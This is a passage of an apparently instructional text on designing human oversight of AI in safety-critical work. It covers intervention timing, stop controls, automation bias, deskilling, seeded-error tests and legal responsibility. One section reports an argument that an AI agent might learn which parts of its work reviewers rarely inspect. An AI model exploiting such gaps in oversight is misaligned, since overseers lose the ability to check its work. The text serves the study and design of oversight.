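A hard limit is suitable if nobody could have a good reason to cross it. Its weakness is that the designer may not foresee a situation in which crossing it would be right. A soft limit allows for such situations but loses its effect if it interrupts operators too often. If operators reach the 80% limit 200 times a month and only two of those settings are dangerous, they will be right to confirm 99% of the time, and they will probably confirm the two dangerous settings as well.

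With last-moment intervention, the person stays in control until only the machine can still prevent an accident. In *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design*, Harel argues that automation should override a human decision only when an accident can't be prevented without immediate action. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on fighter aircraft comes close to following this rule.

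*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The pilot is often disoriented or has lost consciousness in a hard manoeuvre. Air Force Magazine reports that six earlier warning systems did not change the accident rate. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and these systems often warned conscious pilots so early that they ignored the warnings or switched the systems off. Warnings have worked much better in airliners, where the US business aviation association credits them with a 98% reduction in such incidents over two decades (NBAA, 2026).

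Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. To find out when an intervention would annoy pilots, the developers had them dive towards the ground and pull up at their own comfort limit. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that these tests set a "nuisance budget", the range between the point where pilots would no longer find a recovery premature and the last point where it would still clear the ground.

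Pilots did not want the time left to react to fall below about 1.5 seconds, and the system waits until only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remain. As that moment approaches, two arrowheads on the pilot's display converge and a warning sounds. The system then rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5 g) and returns control to the pilot. Nobody could notice the danger, understand it, decide what to do and act within 0.8 seconds, so the late trigger means the system almost never takes control from a pilot who could still have recovered.

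The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and avoiding the collision third. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, from the FAA VAIL project, explains that the system should do nothing when its sensor data may be wrong, because it might fly the aircraft into the ground, and that pilots turn off a system that keeps interfering. Pilots can turn off Auto GCAS or pull up harder than it does. The first pilot it saved pulled 7 g and recovered higher than the system would have alone.

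Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The company helped develop the system, and a count of saves leaves out any harm it may have caused. But the FAA VAIL project reports that F-16s had no ground collisions of this kind in more than eight years after the system was installed. Since six warning systems had made no difference, this is fairly strong evidence that the automatic recovery did. Lyons and colleagues think overtrust remains a danger, because pilots who expect a rescue may fly more aggressively, and the arrowheads show them how close they can go. Their interviews with 15 test pilots can't show how common this is.

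Designers also need to plan how the intervention ends. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, propose a version of Auto GCAS for small civil aircraft. After the recovery, the autopilot could stay on until the pilot disconnects it, return control at once, or go back to its previous state. Staying on seems safest when the pilot may be unconscious. LeClair and colleagues also require a manual disconnect, in case the system activates by mistake.

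### What a stop control should do

A stop button is useless as an override if the harm is complete before anyone can press it, and it may also stop the wrong thing. Suppose the AI has set a heater to 90% and the operator presses stop. If the button halts only the AI, the heater stays at 90% with nothing adjusting it.

Stopping everything can make the danger worse. If an emergency stop button cuts power to both the heater and the cooling pump, the pressure may keep rising after the heat goes off. A surgical robot that lets go when it stops could release a clamped artery. Stopping partway through an operation is often unsafe, so the machine may have to complete several more steps first.

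The team should ask what would happen if someone pressed stop at each step of the operation. The heater probably needs separate controls for "hold this setting", "give me control" and "shut down safely". The shutdown control should start a tested sequence that does not depend on the AI, since the AI may be what has failed.

### Adaptive automation and mode confusion

Control can also change hands routinely. Adaptive automation shifts tasks between the person and the machine in response to the person's workload or an event, such as an alarm or the start of a landing. It can relieve a busy operator and provide practice when the operator has little to do.

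Some evidence suggests that such practice helps. In a 1996 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy temporarily gave an automated monitoring task back to the people supervising it. Afterwards, those people detected more of the automation's failures than people whose task had stayed automated. The result supports scheduled periods of manual work, but not necessarily a system that estimates when someone is overloaded.

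Liang and colleagues suggest adapting the warning time instead. The car would predict how long this driver needs at this moment and add a buffer. A driver expected to need 4 seconds might get 10, and one expected to need 8 might get 16. The approach is promising but depends on how accurate the prediction is. Sensors in the wheel and pedals are well tested for this purpose, whereas methods that infer the driver's mental state are still experimental.

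Changing who does what can cause mode confusion, in which a person believes the system is in one mode when it is in another. If four functions can each be manual or automatic, the system has 16 possible combinations, and the same action may have different effects in each. Harel describes an example from 1967, when the supertanker *Torrey Canyon* was heading for a reef off Cornwall. The crew tried to steer by hand, but someone had mistakenly moved a lever to a mode that disconnected the wheel from the rudder. The ship ran aground carrying 119,000 tons of oil. The lever was only part of the cause, because a risky route and strong winds had brought the ship close to the reef.

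Harel recommends showing the mode clearly and blocking modes that don't fit the situation, such as a maintenance setting during operation. Adaptive systems also need a safeguard against rapid switching. If the AI takes over above 80% on a workload scale and hands back control below 80%, small fluctuations around that level could switch the task back and forth. Handing back control only below 60%, and only after the operator accepts, would prevent most of this switching.

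### AI agents that work through many steps

An AI agent may complete hundreds of steps between human checks. Suppose an agent prepares the vessel for cleaning in 200 steps, including reading records, ordering parts, changing alarm limits and closing valves. If each step has an independent 99.5% chance of being right, the chance that all 200 are right is about 37%. A person who spent a minute approving each step would need 200 minutes and would soon stop looking closely.

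The team can instead choose a few approval points, where the agent waits for a person. Liu and Xu would let AI decide low-risk matters, propose decisions on moderate-risk ones and only support people on high-risk ones. For an agent, it makes sense to grade each action rather than the whole job. The agent can then read records without approval but needs approval to change an alarm limit. Five approvals of six minutes each would take half an hour and leave time to examine the important actions.

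An approval point works only if the approver can see what the action depends on. A request to close a valve at step 150 of a task may depend on a record the agent misread at step 20, so the request should include that record. The agent should also ask before it closes the first of several valves, because waiting for approval halfway through could leave the vessel sealed and heating. If approval comes two hours later, the agent should check that conditions haven't changed before it acts.

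Between approval points, the agent should take only reversible actions as far as possible. It can draft an order without sending it, or prepare a new alarm limit that takes effect at the next shift. But restoring an old setting doesn't always undo the effects of having changed it. If the agent raises an alarm limit for an hour and the pressure climbs during that hour, restoring the limit won't make up for the warning the operator missed.

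Limits on spending and actions restrict the damage from errors that nobody catches. They have to apply to totals as well as single actions, since an agent with a limit of $1,000 per order could still spend $30,000 in 30 orders. Separate software should enforce the limits by refusing any payment or valve command that exceeds them, so that they still hold when the agent has misunderstood its instructions.

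## Testing whether people can supervise the AI as the design assumes

Approval points, stop controls and time budgets protect people only if somebody notices that the AI has made a mistake. If a design depends on a reviewer catching half of the AI's errors, the team should test whether reviewers catch that many, just as it would test a valve. In experiments, trained people supervising an AI often accept errors that they would not have made alone.

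### How supervision fails

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it misses, despite contrary evidence. Forming a judgement takes effort, and a ready answer lets people skip some of it. They may still look at the evidence, but they give less weight to whatever doesn't fit the answer. To measure the bias, researchers take cases that the AI gets wrong and compare people's accuracy with and without its advice. If operators working alone would choose a safe setting in 80 of 100 such cases, but only in 50 after seeing the AI's proposal, the advice has led to 30 more errors. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received drugs they didn't need.

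An operator with several things to watch checks whatever seems most likely to need it, and so checks an AI less often once it has been right for months. This is sensible up to a point, but it becomes complacency when the operator checks less than the stakes justify. Records of what operators open and for how long can show signs of this. For example, an operator who used to open the raw sensor readings for half of the AI's proposals might now open them for one in twenty.

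People can lose situation awareness even while looking at the right screen, because watching a machine choose an action doesn't force them to work out what is going on the way choosing it themselves does. Researchers test for this by freezing a simulator without warning, hiding the displays and asking operators, for example, what the pressure is, why, and where it is heading. Slow or wrong actions just after a person takes over from the machine are another sign of lost awareness.

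Deskilling, the loss of a person's ability to do a task that the AI now usually does, is the easiest of these failures to overlook. Testing the person and the AI together will not reveal it while the AI is working well. The team has to watch people do the job without the AI and compare the results with a baseline collected before the AI was introduced.

Researchers once hoped to predict such failures from the amount of automation. In 2014 a group pooled 18 experiments, ranked the systems in each from less to more automated, and calculated how those ranks correlated with performance, where correlations range from −1 to 1. More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (0.51) and with worse performance when it broke down and people had to continue by hand (−0.34). The group called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. Manual performance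 seemed to suffer most when automation went beyond analysing information and began choosing actions, but that correlation (−0.90) came from only two experiments. Most of the 18 experiments used students as participants.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same effect among expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2014 analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulator study had not properly tested it. The older result is still a reason to leave some choices of action with the operator, as the heater design does, but a team can't predict its own operators' performance from a pooled correlation.

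### When the advice is wrong

Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the details. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists rated this share of mammograms correctly:

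| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these mammograms right. The gap between the columns may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions may have raised accuracy in the first column. Comparing against accuracy without AI avoids this problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below what people achieved without AI.

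When a system goes wrong gradually, people also have to notice the change, as well as individual errors. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had set its answers by hand so that it was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten cases, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

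With the AI's help, the physicians were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. In that first block they did worse than the AI alone. From the second block on they caught some of the AI's errors and did better than it, but they did worse than physicians did before seeing its answer, so patients would have been better off with the AI switched off. Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned the AI's falling reliability unprompted, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

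The physicians could have noticed a problem from how often they disagreed with the AI. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone, and their errors are independent of the AI's. They would disagree with it in two or three of the first ten cases and in eight of the last ten. But a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong. The physicians' first answers were no less accurate than before, yet their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led the physicians to question themselves instead of the system.

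Few real systems fail as fast as this one did. The blocks also came in a fixed order, so something other than the AI's decline may have affected the later results. In a clinic, physicians would have had more information and the patient in front of them, but they would also have been busier.

Language models pose an added problem because their errors come in fluent, detailed prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Lahore ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate such models' output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

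Those physicians scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, and the difference after statistical adjustment was 14 points. Since the other three recommendations were the same for everyone, most of the loss presumably came from the three flawed ones. If all of it did, the loss was about 28 points per flawed case. Using the advice was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants chose to consult it.

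A sceptic could object that such results may show only the ordinary effect of wrong information. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's letter may also be misled, and nobody would call that automation bias. The Lahore trial can't rule this out. Its registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes two groups that both received AI advice. No group worked without advice or received the same errors from a person.

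A trial could separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of believing that an AI wrote it. Two groups would get the same wrong advice, with one told that it came from an AI and the other that it came from a colleague, while a third group worked alone. Suppose the group working alone scores 80%, the "colleague" group 68% and the "AI" group 60%. The wrong advice would then account for 12 points of the "AI" group's 20-point loss, and the belief that an AI wrote it for the other 8. If both advice groups scored the same, it would be inaccurate to call the loss "automation bias".

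The objection seems right about causes, and it affects the choice of remedy, because a course on the weaknesses of AI might recover the 8 points but probably not the 12. It matters much less to a team testing a design, because the patient bears the whole 20-point loss whatever its cause.

### Making people judge first

Cognitive forcing, or making people answer before they see the AI's suggestion, should help if order matters, and there is some evidence that it does. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research that found clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. But Everett and colleagues found only a small and uncertain difference between the two orders.

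The heart-sound experiment tested cognitive forcing directly, and the forcing did not help. Half of the physicians had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and overall they did no better than the others. In the last block they got 52% right, against 65% for the others. The AI was wrong in every case in that block, so any physician who switched to its answer went from right to wrong. Forcing made these physicians reach their own judgement first, but it did not prevent them from abandoning that judgement once they saw the AI's answer.

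This suggests that when a person's first answer conflicts with the AI's, the system could send the case to a second person instead of inviting the first to reconsider. The hospital could also count the conflicts. One physician would find it hard to interpret a rise from two or three in ten to eight in ten, but the same rise across a whole department would be a clear sign that something had changed. Schlicker and colleagues similarly think that hospitals and developers, with monitoring tools, are better placed to detect malfunctions than a physician treating patients under time pressure. They add that requiring a first answer may help preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes extra time.

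Neither of the Lahore trials required physicians to make a first judgement. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the second trial, in which 72 physicians again diagnosed six cases, this time with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on how confident three language models were that it was right. According to the registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

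Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain from cheap cues, but it may not carry over fully to real errors. Other models can probably detect a mistake planted by a researcher more easily than one that language models tend to make, because they may make the same mistake. The score also averages over right and wrong recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the physicians caught more errors, wrongly rejected fewer good recommendations, or both.

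### Skill after routine use

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such an AI performed without it. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI on 1,443 patients at four Polish centres, in the three months before the centres introduced the AI and the three months after.

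Before exposure to AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards they found at least one in 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points. The medical news service HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points for the drop. It also reports an odds ratio of 0.69 for AI exposure after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Applied to the original 28.4%, that ratio gives a rate of about 21.5%, close to the observed 22.4%, so differences in age and sex don't explain the fall.

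The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else, such as a change in workload or staffing over the same months, might explain the effect. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused it.

It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over years. They may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the AI's marker, and that habit might wear off within weeks. Budzyń and colleagues wrote of an effect on "behaviour". A follow-up study could distinguish the two by taking the AI away and measuring how quickly detection recovers. Either way, a hospital that relies on its doctors to carry on when the AI is down, or to find what it misses, should measure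 how well they do so.

### Agents and the people who supervise them

In the heart-sound and diagnosis experiments, people judged one answer at a time in a single sitting. Supervising an AI agent is harder, and Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that doing it for long makes people worse at it.

Someone who uses an agent is trying to get their own work done while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for instance, have treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do, and assumed that code is correct if it passes its tests. After enough routine requests, people stop paying attention to what they approve. They also get less practice at the work itself, which makes them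 less able to manage without the shortcuts.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make this worse over time. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, and the next reviewer will have even less information to judge the work by. An agent might also learn which parts of its work people rarely inspect.

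Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have no data showing the whole loop in operation. Part of their evidence for mental decline comes from programmers' own accounts and from a study of brain activity in people writing essays. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize as a long plan unfolds. This difference makes agents harder to supervise, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. They respond more convincingly to the hope that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. People tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical, so training on their preferences may not produce a system that is easy to check.

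Developers can limit what the agent may do without approval, group related steps into one review, and have software check whatever needs no judgement. Employers can enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, split long jobs among several reviewers, and bar anyone who gains from an approval from giving it. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people record their own view first, but the heart-sound results, published three months later, make this look less promising on its own. Breaks, rotation and separate roles have the advantage of not relying on reviewers to notice when their attention has slipped.

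### Looking for failures before building the system

Most such problems are expensive to fix once the product is finished. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method for finding them at the design stage. A team draws the work as a diagram with separate lanes for the person and the AI, and marks every point where information crosses between them. For each crossing, the team goes through a general list of failures, rewrites the relevant ones to fit the job, and traces their causes and effects through the diagram.

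The list includes output that changes a lot when the input barely changes, output that doesn't show how uncertain it is, and poor performance at the edge of the conditions the system was designed for. The team also asks whether people will use the output as intended, misuse it or ignore it.

In the worked example, an AI suggests where to fit an unplanned arrival into an airport's landing sequence. The suggested order might keep changing, or the controller might take too long to understand it. If either happens often, the controller may start to ignore the suggestions or accept them without understanding them. Larwood and colleagues took the idea for this example from an incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency.

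For the heater, the analysis might identify a pressure sensor whose readings slowly drift low. The AI proposes more heat, and the forecast on the operator's screen supports the proposal because it uses the same sensor. Only the mechanical gauge shows a different pressure. The team can then test operators with this specific, realistic error.

### Seeding errors

In a seeded-error test, the team plants known mistakes among the AI's proposals and counts how many the operator catches. Mitchell and colleagues call these mistakes "canaries". The test has an advantage over ordinary records because the team knows the right answers in advance.

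Suppose operators catch all of 59 seeded errors. If they missed 5% of such errors on average, the chance of a perfect result would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than about 5%. If operators miss one, the team needs 93 seeded errors to reach the same conclusion. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is no higher than about 1%, the team would need operators to catch all of 299 seeded errors.

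The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but 59 versions of the drifting sensor mostly test whether operators look at the mechanical gauge. If one operator handles all 59, the team learns very little about the other operators.

Test results also depend on how often errors appear. If half of the proposals in a test are wrong, operators will soon start looking for errors and will catch ones they would miss in a normal week. The heater's operator approves ten large changes a shift. With one seeded error in every 50 proposals, an error would appear once in five shifts, and 59 errors would take 295 shifts, or a little over three months at three shifts a day. A simulator could produce a result within days, but it would probably overstate how many errors operators catch in real work. It makes sense to use the simulator for errors too dangerous to plant anywhere else, and to seed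 errors slowly during real work to measure how well people pay attention.

If the team plants a bad setting during real work, separate software has to block it even if the operator approves it. Operators should know that the team plants errors, though not when. But they may then begin to assume that the software will stop any bad setting they let through. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people adapt to whatever an employer measures. If bonuses depend on how many errors operators catch, they will get good at recognizing planted errors, which is a different skill from recognizing real ones.

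The team also needs to include correct proposals that look unusual and measure how often operators wrongly override them, because an operator who rejected every proposal would catch all 59 errors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that physicians frequently dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions. The team can then put the catch rate, the wrong-override rate and the AI's own error rate into the joint error formula to work out whether the operator's review makes the process safer.

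Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone. A high-risk design should normally meet both standards once the team has weighted errors by the harm they do, because failing the first means the review isn't making the work safer, and failing the second means the work would be safer without the AI.

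### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Once the system is running, the easiest figure to collect is how often people override it. Managers may be pleased if this is only 1%, but two very different plants could report it. Each of these handles 1,000 proposals:

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals from the AI | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals the operator overrides | 9 | 8 |
| Correct proposals the operator overrides | 1 | 2 |
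| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors left after review | 2 | 94 |

Plant A has a good AI and alert operators. Plant B has a poor AI and operators who approve almost anything. A falling rejection rate is just as hard to interpret, because the AI may have improved or the operators may have stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at review times too. If people spend less and less time on each proposal while their approval rate stays the same, or if they spend no more time on complicated proposals than on simple ones, their attention is probably fading. But operators also get faster with practice, so the best test is to insert deliberate errors and count how many they catch. The operators in Plant B would miss about 92% of these, assuming they are as hard to spot as real errors.

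### Shadow mode and staged release

In shadow mode, the AI runs on live cases while people work as before, without seeing its output. The team later compares the AI's proposals with the answers that proved correct. The heater's AI would produce 60 proposals a shift, or 5,400 in a 30-day month. If 4% were wrong, the team would have 216 errors after a month, with no risk to anyone. These make better seeded errors than invented ones because they are mistakes this AI makes.

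Shadow mode tests only the AI, not people's supervision of it, because the people doing the work don't see its proposals and so can't be misled by them. In continuous processes, it also can't show what the AI's actions would have led to. If the AI would have turned the heat up at 10:00 and the operator didn't, every later reading comes from a vessel that the operator controlled. The team can judge the AI's first step but has to simulate what would have followed. This problem doesn't arise when the AI reads a single X-ray, because its reading doesn't change the image.

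After shadow mode, the team can release the system in stages. The operator might approve all 60 changes a shift on one vessel for the first month, then only the large ones, with other vessels added later. The team should write down in advance what each stage requires, such as no dangerous proposals in the last 5,000 and no misses in 59 seeded errors, and what would return the system to the previous stage. Otherwise the team is likely to make these decisions based on a deadline.

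Each stage also needs its own seeded-error test. An operator who approves every change knows how the vessel is behaving that day, and may catch errors they would miss after the AI takes over the small changes. Results from the first stage could therefore overstate how well operators catch errors in the second.

Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, recommend similar repetition during design. Their framework, which comes from aviation, follows a system from early concept to operation, as the technology and people's readiness to work with it mature. In each round, assessors examine critical scenarios and grade ten areas, including safety, human factors and liability, as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. The designers then either change the design and repeat the round or move on to a more mature version.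 The framework leaves out generative AI and systems that adapt during use. A team working on those would at least have to repeat its tests whenever the model changes.

### Keeping people in practice

Mitchell and colleagues want people to do the underlying task regularly without AI. For the heater, an operator might run one shift in twenty manually. An operator who works 220 shifts a year would then run 11 manually, which would provide practice and show whether the skill is fading.

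A few shifts can't reveal a small decline in one person's performance. Budzyń and colleagues needed 1,443 patients to detect a six-point drop, and their confidence interval was still wide. The team should therefore pool results across operators to detect gradual loss of skill, and use simulator exercises to find individuals who can no longer cope with a takeover.

If the AI improves results, patients or workers lose that benefit on days when people work without it. One way to reduce this loss is to let the person finish the job alone and have the AI check it before anything irreversible happens. For example, a doctor could examine a section of bowel without the AI's markers, then see what it had flagged before moving on. This preserves less independence than a fully manual day, since the doctor knows that help is coming. If a person is meant to take over when the AI fails, some of the practice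 has to be without any help. If operators can no longer do the job unaided, the team has to retrain them or find another fallback.

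## Assigning responsibility and meeting legal duties of human oversight

Even if tests show that operators catch 90% of the AI's errors, somebody has to answer for any harm caused by the other 10%. That can mean taking the blame, paying compensation, or explaining what went wrong and fixing it. These duties can fall on different people. For example, an owner might have to compensate an injured worker even if nobody is to blame for the accident.

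### The ethical risks of each arrangement

Suppose the heater's AI opens the vent by itself to relieve the pressure, and the steam scalds a worker. The developer had tested the AI thoroughly, the owner had followed the instructions, and the operator had no time to step in. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of case a "responsibility gap", in which a machine that learns causes harm that nobody could foresee or prevent, so nobody seems responsible. The risk of such a gap is greatest when the human is out of the loop.

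The responsibility gap is often smaller than it looks. The owner could not have foreseen the burn, but knew that the AI might behave unexpectedly and chose to run it anyway. That is a good reason to make the owner pay, even if it is not a reason to blame anyone.

If several firms contributed to the harm, a court also has to divide the cost. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest learning from British cases about mesothelioma, a deadly disease caused by asbestos. Several employers had exposed the same workers, and nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure, so one that accounted for 10 of a worker's 20 years would pay half. Later that year, Parliament let mesothelioma victims claim the full amount from any one of the employers. This protects victims better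 when some of the firms have gone bankrupt, which could also matter after an accident involving an AI start-up.

A human on the loop is an obvious person to blame for an accident. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and an overseer can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

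In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road. As Chiodo and colleagues recount, the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, and the Uber employee at the wheel had nothing to do but watch. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. But its developers had not programmed it to recognize a jaywalker, and it spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver was held criminally liable, and Uber was not.

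The driver was partly to blame. They had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone, and an attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian in time. But Uber had created a job in which attention was likely to lapse, and its warning came too late for anyone to use, since drivers in the takeover experiments needed 2.7 seconds on average.

Having a human make the final decision makes it clearer who is responsible, but it can do harm if that person decides worse than the AI. If the AI errs in 1% of cases and a physician in 4%, leaving 10,000 decisions to the physician leads to 300 more errors. Making responsibility clearer in this way would leave patients worse off, unless the AI's errors were on average at least four times as harmful as the physician's.

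All three arrangements can also leave the affected person with no chance to contest a decision. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, points out that people may not know that AI influenced a decision about them. Even if they do, a general explanation of the system may not tell them what happened in their own case. Crick wants people to have notice, reasons, a way to challenge the decision, and redress. In high-risk work, a challenge is of little use unless it comes before the harm. If an AI ranks an emergency patient as low priority, an appeal the following week is too late. The patient could ask a nurse to look again, provided the nurse has the authority to change the ranking.

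### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats began using the term "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more exactly with two conditions. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues tried to make those conditions usable for designers.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. If the heater's AI opens the vent whenever the pressure is high, even when someone is standing beside it, the AI tracks the pressure but not people's reason for caring about it, which is to prevent injuries.

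The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper technical and moral understanding of it. This person must know what the system can do and what effects it may have, and recognize their own responsibility for those effects. The heater would fail this condition if the engineer who designed the venting had left and the remaining staff knew only which buttons to press.

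Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system in real time. A fixed emergency cut-off can meet both if an engineer chose the pressure limit to protect people and understood the consequences. Meaningful human control is therefore different from the ability to change an outcome as it happens. Its weakness is that one well-informed designer is enough to satisfy the tracing condition, so an operator who understands very little about the system could still take the blame.

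Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four design properties that help prevent this. The first is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Makers of self-driving cars already specify an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which the car can drive itself. The moral version also specifies what the system ought to do. The heater's AI might be able to open the vent at any time, but the team could forbid it to do so while anyone is inside the safety barrier. Such limits are hard to draw, since keeping the vent shut to protect one worker could burst the vessel and kill several. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the moral boundaries will remain blurred, partly because people disagree about them, and want people rather than the AI to decide when to depart from them.

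The second property is that people and the AI have compatible models of the task, their roles and each other's limits. The heat goes uncontrolled, for example, if the operator thinks the AI is controlling it while the AI is waiting for the operator to do so.

The third is that people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems, that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. The operator who needed 50 seconds to deal with a fault that became dangerous in 45 lacked the ability to prevent the accident, so responsibility for it belongs to whoever decided to fit the more powerful heater and rely on the operator.

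The fourth is an explicit link between the AI's actions and the people whose decisions led to them. Someone who sets the venting pressure should know at the time that they are responsible for the result, and an investigator should later be able to trace a burn back to that decision. This is difficult if dozens of people and several pieces of software contributed, so the team has to record design decisions as well as the operator's actions.

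Research on automated driving has gone furthest towards measuring meaningful human control, though a common objection is that nobody can measure it. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes a method that scores how far each person involved with a vehicle can exert such control. Calvert agrees, however, that the concept does not yet give explicit enough guidance for safety-critical systems and that researchers' interpretations of it have diverged. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call their four properties necessary but not sufficient, and do not say how much of each is enough.

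A single score could hide a serious gap, though. If an operator scored 0.9 for knowledge, 0.9 for authority and 0.1 for having enough time, the average of 0.63 would look acceptable, but the operator would still act too late. The objection is strongest against the tracking condition, because people disagree about which moral reasons matter. It is weaker against the rule about ability, authority and responsibility, because a team can test whether the operator has the time, knowledge and means to act.

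### Classifying arrangements by the questions the machine asks

The phrase "human in the loop" covers arrangements that give people very different amounts of influence. Chiodo and colleagues classify these arrangements by treating the person as the oracle in an oracle machine, a concept from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can query an outside source, the oracle, and continue with the answer.

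A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different results. A chance to stop the machine does not count. Let *x* be the situation, *h* the machine's calculation and *f* the person's way of answering a question. The three main setups are:

- **Trivial monitoring:** the machine makes no real query. The output is *h*(*x*), or nothing if the person stops it.
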